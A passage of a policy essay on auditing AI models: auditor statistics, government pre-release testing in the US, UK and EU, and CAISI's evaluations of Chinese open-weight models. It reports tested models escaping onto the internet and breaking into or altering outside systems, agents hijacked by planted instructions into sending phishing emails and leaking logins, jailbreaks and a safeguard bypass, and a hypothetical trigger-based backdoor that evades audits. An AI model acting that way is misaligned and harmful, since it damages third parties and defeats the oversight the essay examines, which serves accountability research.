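If a finding by any one of the five auditors counts, a real flaw goes undetected only when all five miss it, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The chance of a false alarm also rises, to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Requiring a majority nearly eliminates false alarms but detects a real flaw only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single auditor, because each auditor is more likely to miss the flaw than to find it. If each had a 60% chance of finding it, a majority would find it 68% of the time.

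The last rule is the worst for the public. Larkfield can hire all five, keep control of publication and release one favourable report. It will have a clean report to release unless all five find the flaw, so its chance of having one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This can happen even if every auditor is honest and the published report accurately describes what its auditor found. A buyer who sees a clean report should ask how many audits the company commissioned. Developers could register each audit before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that others could notice a missing report.

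Auditors Larkfield has not hired publish their own results, so Larkfield no longer has that choice. But those who find nothing rarely write it up, so the result is close to the "any one finding" rule applied to many more auditors. If 100 outside auditors each had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, at least one would do so 99% of the time.

Rechecking works better than voting. Suppose somebody tries to reproduce each reported flaw, and confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. With five auditors, the chance that a real flaw is confirmed is then 89%, and the chance of a false alarm is 2.5%. Rechecking is possible because a report of a flaw comes with evidence that others can test. A report that an auditor found nothing comes with much less evidence, but a vote gives both kinds of report the same weight.

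All of this assumes that the auditors make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they share a benchmark or copy whoever published first. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who check how a developer ran its tests from those who use their own methods. Five assessors who only check how the tests were run could all accept the same bad test.

Suppose the five auditors share a method half the time, and so all get the same result, and work independently the other half.

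| Outcome | Always independent | Same method half the time | Always the same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one finding counts: real flaw comes out | 92% | 66% | 40% |
| A majority must agree: real flaw comes out | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| Developer has a clean report despite the flaw | 99% | 79% | 60% |
| Any one finding counts: false alarm | 23% | 14% | 5% |

Five auditors who all use the same method are no better than one. Larkfield would also find it harder to get a clean report to publish, but only because the auditors would no longer disagree. Someone with money for five audits should spend it on different methods, languages and kinds of expertise.

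### When auditors disagree

Auditors can contradict each other even when all of them are competent. In the independent example, all five have the same skill, yet 91% of the time some find the real flaw and others miss it. A hospital deciding whether to use Heron could easily get two favourable reports and one alarming one.

The hospital should first check whether all three teams tested the same version, with the same filters and for the same problem. If only one team looked at medical advice, the other teams' results don't contradict its finding. Then somebody should try to reproduce the alarming result. If a competent team follows the original steps many times and can't reproduce it, that is strong evidence against the finding. Two general reports are very weak evidence against it if the teams that wrote them never tried those steps.

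Sometimes auditors agree on the facts and disagree only about the threshold, and further tests could not settle that disagreement. Auditors should therefore report the measurement separately from their verdict, so that readers who would set a different threshold can still use the measurement.

### The developers' objections

Outside auditors who have only customer accounts can't leak weights or internal documents, because they have never seen them. Developers' worry about secrets is therefore a weak objection to letting these auditors in.

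Hazardous findings are a more serious problem. If someone discovers how to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon, publishing the method could help a terrorist before the developer fixes the flaw. The EU Code allows a longer delay when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI handles this kind of research through a programme that selects applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. This protects the public from the method but may also prevent them from learning that the flaw existed. A better agreement would keep the method secret but let the researcher say, after a fixed period, what kind of flaw they found and whether the developer had fixed it.

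Testing can also do damage directly. In July 2026, Anthropic models being tested escaped onto the open internet and broke into systems at three organisations. Anthropic paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. It now requires outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a secure environment that has no internet access by default. Rules like this are reasonable for anyone testing an AI agent that can act on its own, but they don't justify stopping a researcher from asking a released chatbot about tenancy law.

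Invalid reports may be the most time-consuming problem in practice. If reading a report takes two hours and one report in five is valid, reviewers spend ten hours for each real flaw. Requiring evidence that others can reproduce might raise the valid share to one in two and reduce that time to four hours. But such a rule can be too strict. OpenAI's programme accepts reports that hidden text can hijack an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time wouldn't qualify, but a criminal who made ten separate attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

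Outsiders also vary widely in skill, which matters a great deal when they declare a model safe, because they may have missed flaws by not knowing where to look. Skill matters less when they report a flaw, because a reviewer can check the evidence without knowing who sent it. It is therefore sensible to accept reports of flaws from anybody, but assurances of safety only from auditors with a proven record.

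### What the shortage of auditors means

There aren't enough people to do the audits that laws and agreements now call for. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the state's audit as a job for a profession that does not exist. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. By that standard, even well-known firms might struggle to staff a full audit.

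Worthless reports are arguably a reason to keep the field closed. Experts are scarce, and reviewing these reports takes time they could spend inside a developer, looking for problems that nobody else can see. If opening the field meant sending every complaint to the same few hundred specialists, it would probably do more harm than good.

But the shortage is mainly of people who can carry out a whole audit. Far more people can find one flaw in a subject they know well. A nurse may notice a dangerous dose that a security engineer would miss, and she can report it without leaving her job. Stanford HAI estimates that thousands of specialists around the world could help test these systems. Less specialised staff could sort the reports first and reject those that lack evidence, leaving the difficult cases to the experts.

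Opening the field would also produce more auditors. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", which is hard to show without ever having been allowed to test a model. Published findings that others have reproduced would give newcomers a record that doesn't depend on a developer's recommendation. Those findings would make it harder for a developer to use the EU Code's exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

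The shortage is therefore a good reason to let more people look for flaws, provided somebody pays for sorting and rechecking the reports, though it is a poor reason to let more people issue certificates. Developers should bear most of the cost, since they would otherwise have to pay someone to find the same flaws, but they shouldn't run the only office that receives the reports. A body funded by several developers could keep its own copy of each report and publish how long each company took to respond.

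## Government testing of closed models on the vendor's terms

The US government can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. The developer chooses which version to hand over and when to launch, while a US agency chooses most of the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, and in September 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had declined to let it test a new model before release. The EU AI Office can legally demand access, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Governments have good reason to do the most sensitive tests themselves, but the American agency is short of money, has stopped publishing its research and is moving closer to the White House.

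### One test, step by step

If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, wanted the US government to test Heron before launch, it would first need an agreement with CAISI, which the government had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover tests before and after release, but NIST didn't announce how long a test lasts or what CAISI may publish. Signing is voluntary, so Larkfield could launch Heron without contacting CAISI.

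President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified cyber tests. Larkfield could ask whether Heron is covered, but it might never see the tests.

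Reaching the NSA's threshold would bring Heron into the process, but it wouldn't mean that Heron had failed. The order sets no level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons could fall outside the process. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity among the agency's priorities. Heron's effect on distressed users would probably go untested again.

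Larkfield then chooses which version to supply. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. This matters for Heron, which would have exceeded Larkfield's own cyberattack limit without its filters. CAISI would also want the filtered version, to test how well the safeguards work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, but only for models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. No public rule requires Larkfield to supply the version it will sell.

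The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Companies reportedly worried that a longer window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

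Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the EU Code's norm for an evaluation, so the full window might be just long enough. But 30 days is a maximum, and Larkfield could offer only five days. The testers might get extra time if Larkfield gives Heron to its partners well before the public launch.

CAISI has the most control during testing. It can choose the tasks and bring in specialists from other agencies, and the agreements allow it to work in classified settings. It could therefore check whether Heron's answers reveal weapons information that the government keeps secret. Pell, the private security firm, couldn't do that without security clearances and the government's help.

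CAISI would then tell Larkfield what it found. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so Larkfield would decide which problems to fix. The order also says its framework doesn't authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models. If CAISI thought Heron was dangerous and Larkfield disagreed, Larkfield could still launch on schedule.

The public might learn nothing about any of this. In late 2024 the agency, under an earlier name, and its British counterpart published detailed reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier agreements with Anthropic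 and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing. If Larkfield announced that the government had tested Heron, a hospital considering buying it would have no official report to check the announcement against.

| Step | What the agency decides | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | What terms to seek | Whether to sign |
| Coverage | Which models count as "covered" (the NSA) | Whether to submit a model for that decision |
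| Version | What to ask for | Which version to supply, and with which safeguards |
| Window | How to use the time | When to give access, and for how much of the 30 days |
| Testing | Tasks, methods and staff | Conditions on use and confidentiality, by negotiation |
| Feedback | What to tell the vendor | What to fix |
| Release | Nothing, under the framework | Whether and when to launch |
| Publication | Whether to publish, within the agreed terms | What to announce about the test, within the same terms |

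### How the government pulled a model anyway

Despite these terms, the government can still restrict a model after the vendor launches it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

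Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest public view of how CAISI's testing affects a product, but the testing happened after release, and the account of CAISI's verdict comes from the company whose safeguards were tested.

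Anthropic also says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. If so, the government used an extremely blunt measure against a fairly minor problem. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government hasn't published the evidence needed to check it.

OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration, and released it publicly on 9 July. Five senators objected to this approach in an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real, but complained about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked which laws the administration was relying on, what criteria it used and how a company could appeal. They also warned that customers who can't predict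 whether an American model will stay available may switch to Chinese ones.

A bad result from CAISI therefore has no fixed consequence. The vendor might ignore it, or the Commerce Department might shut the model down within hours. Of the five choices, the threshold and the consequence belong to the government when it decides to step in and to the vendor otherwise. Neither the vendor nor its customers can tell in advance whether the government will step in.

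### The unpublished framework

Publishing the framework that the June order called for might have answered some of the senators' questions. A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished it by the 1 August deadline, and *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably resemble the tests already under way. On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

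The day before, 28 organisations had written to President Trump asking him to release it. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was signed by groups as politically different as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They argued that a process that gives the government first access to powerful models, and perhaps a say in who else gets them, needs public oversight. They also thought that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies entrench their position.

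The complaint about smaller companies seems right. The Next Web reported that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. A small company that makes a closed model would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. It also couldn't prepare for the tests as early as its larger competitors could, and that might delay its release.

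There are reasonable arguments for keeping part of the framework secret, as the letter accepts. A developer that knows the test questions could train its model on the answers, whereas a carmaker that knows the details of a crash test still has to build a stronger car. A published cyber threshold might show hostile governments which abilities the NSA worries about most. Companies would also share less if they expected their technical details to become public. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract attackers, so the government needs to protect whatever it collects.

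None of these reasons applies to the whole document. The government could withhold the test questions, the exact threshold and the vendor's secrets, and still publish who makes the decisions, which kinds of risk they consider, how long testing takes and how a vendor can appeal. It could also publish a short notice after each test, giving the model version, the test dates and whether the safeguards were on. This would help an attacker very little and would let a buyer check whether the government had tested the product on sale.

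### Britain's access and the EU's legal power

The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than CAISI but no more right to see a model. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models.

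The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The request may explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Either way, Britain's pre-release testing of American models depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the vendors. Without it, the institute has to wait until a model is on sale and test it as any customer could.

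The EU AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act if a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission, which includes the office, can demand access through the developer's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't explicitly mention weights, so a developer might dispute a demand for them. A developer that refuses access altogether risks the same fine as one that breaches its other duties under the Act.

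The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, provided they are independent of AI developers and have the right technical expertise. This could work better than a purely public or purely private audit, because a public body would choose the auditor and the law would secure the auditor's access. It would also reduce the need to hire permanent staff. But specialists are scarce, so the Commission may struggle to find experts who meet its independence rules.

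The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the AI Office has since used it to evaluate a model. Even if there have been no formal cases, the power may still have had an effect, because a developer facing a large fine may cooperate before the Commission makes a formal request. But without a formal case, nobody would have tested how much access a developer must give.

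Article 92 also doesn't create a routine test before every release. The AI Office needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, and it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. A willing vendor could give CAISI or the British institute a model sooner than the AI Office is likely to get one through this procedure. The EU's power is most useful against an unwilling vendor, which the other two bodies can't compel to cooperate. After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Unlike the American export controls, these measures follow a procedure set out in a public law.

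### Which tests a government should do

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. They concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could do black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security, under public oversight.

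Their reasons are the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking developers' claims. Someone testing whether an unfiltered model can help build a biological weapon may end up with dangerous instructions, so it makes sense to limit how many private firms hold them. A government laboratory can also compare the model's answers with classified knowledge. Neither point applies to checking whether a company followed its release checklist, and accountancy firms have long experience of such work.

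Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms but also want public supervision, so the two proposals differ mainly over who should do the deep tests. CAISI may not have the access that the first proposal requires. NIST has announced that developers supply models with reduced safeguards, but it hasn't announced any access to weights or internal computations.

CAISI also lacks the staff for this work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees to do it. ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The same money would buy at most ten audits a year, by Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates,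 at AAL-2, the level they want leading companies to reach soon.

Developers can fill some of the gap. Anthropic has promised the government computing power and help from its technical staff during tests. This is useful because Anthropic's engineers can get its models running properly much faster than outsiders can. But the agency would then rely on the vendor for the model, the machines and part of the expertise. Like an unpaid assessor, it would have a reason to avoid upsetting the vendor, because it would need access to the next model.

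Political pressure is a more serious objection, because it doesn't go away when the agency gets more money. The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

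Critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute the agency's findings to suit the industry. They didn't cite a case where this had happened, and others argued that being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. Both could be true, but because the agency publishes nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone was interfering with it.

Some of the pressure on CAISI comes from its mandate, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. An agency with those duties may find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is dangerous. It has had less difficulty with foreign models, and its website still links to its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. Political pressure could also make testing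 harsher, for instance if an administration wanted to punish a company it disliked.

Congress could end CAISI's dependence on vendors by giving it a legal right to test models, as the EU has done for its own regulator. On its own, this might make the political problem worse, because an agency that can demand any company's model is more useful to a president who wants to reward or punish companies. The same law should therefore give the director a fixed term and require the agency to publish a summary of each test by a set date, with only the dangerous details removed. Testing by a second government would add protection, since the White House can't easily suppress a result that the British government also has. That protection was missing while the administration's request to keep new models from the British institute was in effect.

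## Auditing an open-weight model without the developer

Anyone with the hardware and the skill can audit an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI audited GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and published its assessment about three weeks after the model came out. The assessment covered subjects on which Z.ai had published no results, such as how readily the model helps with cyberattacks. But auditors can't tell from the weights how a developer trained a model or how it handles its customers' data, and if they find that a model is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies people already have.

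### From download to publication

The auditor should download the weights from the developer's own page and record the exact version, because developers often publish several and other people upload modified copies under similar names. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, so two auditors can compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same model. Versions can also differ in how much they are compressed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI chose a version with one byte per weight instead of two, because Z.ai seemed to run that version for its own customers.

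The auditor next checks the licence, which may limit what they can do with the model. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) welcomed Google's decision to release its Gemma 4 models under a standard licence, since custom licences can be hard to interpret. Licences do little to stop misuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

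The auditor then runs the model on machines it owns or rents, which can be the most expensive step. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes, almost seven times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

A model's score can depend on its settings, including how randomly it chooses words, how long it may reason, and what standing instructions it receives, so the auditor should choose these before testing and write them down. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommended. When it left out Z.ai's suggested prompt for mathematics, scores fell by 5–10%. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which suggests it had set the model up properly. Without a check like this, a developer could blame any bad result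 on the auditor's mistakes.

The auditor then tests both what the model can do, such as writing working attack code, and whether it will do it when asked. The auditor also has to decide how much effort the model can put into each task. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, CAISI let each model send up to 300 messages per task, but a patient attacker might allow many more.

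An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal computations, which is why the lie-detection experiment described earlier used open-weight models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers only the model's behavior, so it doesn't show whether examining its computations would have revealed more.

The auditor should then find out how well the safeguards survive changes to the model. People who have the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Özcan and colleagues add that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for their own purposes, and that standard tests often miss the damage. CAISI didn't test any modified versions of GLM-5.2, and it describes its results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. An auditor who tests a modified version should keep it in a secure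 environment and never publish it.

A score is hard to interpret without reference models tested in the same way, so an audit of an open-weight model may still need help from the vendors of closed models. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American closed models whose filters had been switched off for the capability tests. Without those vendors' cooperation, an auditor would have to leave the filters on and might underrate the American models.

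Finally, the auditor should publish the model version, settings, scoring rules and results so that others can repeat the work. If some test questions must stay private, the auditor could let a second institute run those tests.

| Step | What the vendor of a closed model would have to allow |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights and record the version | A copy of the weights, or a promise to keep one version unchanged |
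| Check the licence | Terms of service that permit the planned tests |
| Run the model on the auditor's machines | A copy of the weights |
| Fix the settings | Control over any settings the service hides |
| Test capabilities | Nothing beyond a customer account, unless the auditor wants the filters off |
| Test safeguards | Permission to try to get around them |
| Examine internals | White-box access |
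| Test modified versions | Further training of the model |
| Compare with reference models | The same access to each closed model in the comparison |
| Publish | Freedom to publish without the vendor's approval |

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published five evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026 that show how an auditor can test an open-weight model without the developer. It carried out the last one jointly with the UK AI Security Institute.

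| Model | Published | Main reference models | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind leading US models |
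| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed US models | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but far behind the best US models |

The first evaluation was the broadest, with 19 benchmarks, and produced the worst security results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

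GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though it resisted CAISI's custom attacks less well than American closed models did. Its refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attack code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

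For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks into a single score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The lead of 460 points means that on a task V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had put V4 level with models only two months old.

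CAISI (2025) also measured political censorship and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

Kimi K3 was an exception to the usual procedure. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between the two dates. The institutes say they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve the most serious result, arbitrary code execution on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average.

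The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to weakly protected companies than to a well-run bank.

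The other evaluations mostly tell a buyer about models the buyer would run itself. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI tested the first DeepSeek models on downloaded weights, not through the company's service. CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2 and warns that hosted versions might give different results, especially on safeguards. It tested the American closed models through their vendors' services, with the public filters switched on for the security tests. Those tests therefore compared American models with filters to Chinese models without any. That comparison is realistic for a company choosing between them, although the company could add its own filters. It doesn't show which developer trained its model more carefully.

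### The criticism that the tests served policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the first evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the V4 evaluation.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He objects that CAISI used private tests nobody could check, didn't test American models for American bias, and blurred the difference between DeepSeek's hosted service, which sends users' prompts to China, and downloaded weights, which send nothing. Hartford makes uncensored models himself, so he has a stake in how governments treat them. He also wrongly says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. CAISI included gpt-oss,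 the only open model from an American developer in the comparison.

Hartford is right that a model running on your own machine doesn't report to its developer. But if a company gives a locally run agent access to its email and passwords, an outside attacker can try to trick the agent into sending them away. In CAISI's hijacking tests, such attacks succeeded much more often against DeepSeek's models. Watching a bare model's network traffic, as Hartford suggests, wouldn't reveal this weakness.

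CAISI has answered part of the criticism about the choice of tests. In the V4 evaluation, it states that it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. This means it couldn't drop tests on which V4 did well, although it could still have chosen tests on which it expected Chinese models to do badly. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding DeepSeek more expensive the year before.

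Brand and Lambert make a more technical objection. They trace V4's large deficit to three tests: PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language; CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles; and ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (estimated) |
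| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (high school mathematics) | 99% | 96% |

CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest. It also gave each of five subject areas equal weight, and V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so a poor result on either could lower its overall score a lot. Nearly every model scores above 90% on the easier tests, so those tests can't separate the models well. Brand and Lambert point out that an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a similar method on different tests, has put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months since early 2025. They also think CAISI's simple testing software understates what all the models can do. They disagree about the true gap, and Lambert believes closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

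McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, also concluded that V4 couldn't compete with the leading American models, and took this as a sign that US export controls were working. It seems safe to say that V4 was several months behind, but a policy that depends on the gap being eight months rather than four would need better evidence.

Nobody outside government appears to have repeated a full CAISI evaluation, and CAISI's private tests would prevent an exact repeat. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench but were unnamed, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), so an outsider could repeat only K3's half of the comparison. Irregular, a security firm, ran K3 on its own machines for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found strong performance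 on self-contained hacking tasks, including some that required breaking into several computers. Irregular used different tests from CAISI's, so its results add to the official ones without confirming them.

Even CAISI's own scores vary slightly. It scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, and the joint report two weeks later gave the same model 24%. The joint report doesn't explain the difference, which is far too small to affect the ranking but could matter to a government that set a threshold at 23%.

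Political influence may be easier to see in what CAISI publishes than in how it tests. It has a mandate to publish evaluations of Chinese models, but it normally returns its findings on an unreleased American model to the vendor. A reader could easily conclude that Chinese models have more flaws simply because more of their flaws are public.

### What the weights don't show

A model's weights don't include the data it was trained on. DeepSeek has described some of its training data, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that the company doesn't make clear which material it collected from the web itself and which came from existing datasets. An auditor therefore can't search the data for leaked test questions. CAISI partly addresses this problem by using tests that no developer should have seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but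 on CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The weights also contain no record of what the developer did, such as whether it ignored its own safety team. Z.ai has no obligation to let an American agency see its files or interview its staff.

An audit of downloaded weights doesn't cover the developer's hosted service. The service may add filters that make the model safer, or keep users' conversations in a country where the authorities can demand them. A hospital whose staff use DeepSeek's app needs a separate review of the app.

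Hidden behaviour is the hardest problem for an auditor. If somebody trained a model to write insecure code only when a request names a particular company, an auditor could run 100,000 tests without mentioning that company and find nothing wrong. Having the weights helps, but nobody has a reliable method of finding a behaviour without some idea of what to look for. The investigator in the *AuditBench* experiments often failed even with the best tool. A clean audit of a model's weights is therefore good evidence about the behaviours the auditor tested, but much weaker evidence about any others.

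### Whether federal review should cover open-weight models

The voluntary framework the White House finished in August 2026 covers only closed models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include the most capable ones. It is unclear whether it has.

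Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that any reason for checking a closed model applies equally to an open one. He agrees with Nvidia and other companies that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the models should still undergo safety review. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the newer model skip testing because its weights would be public.

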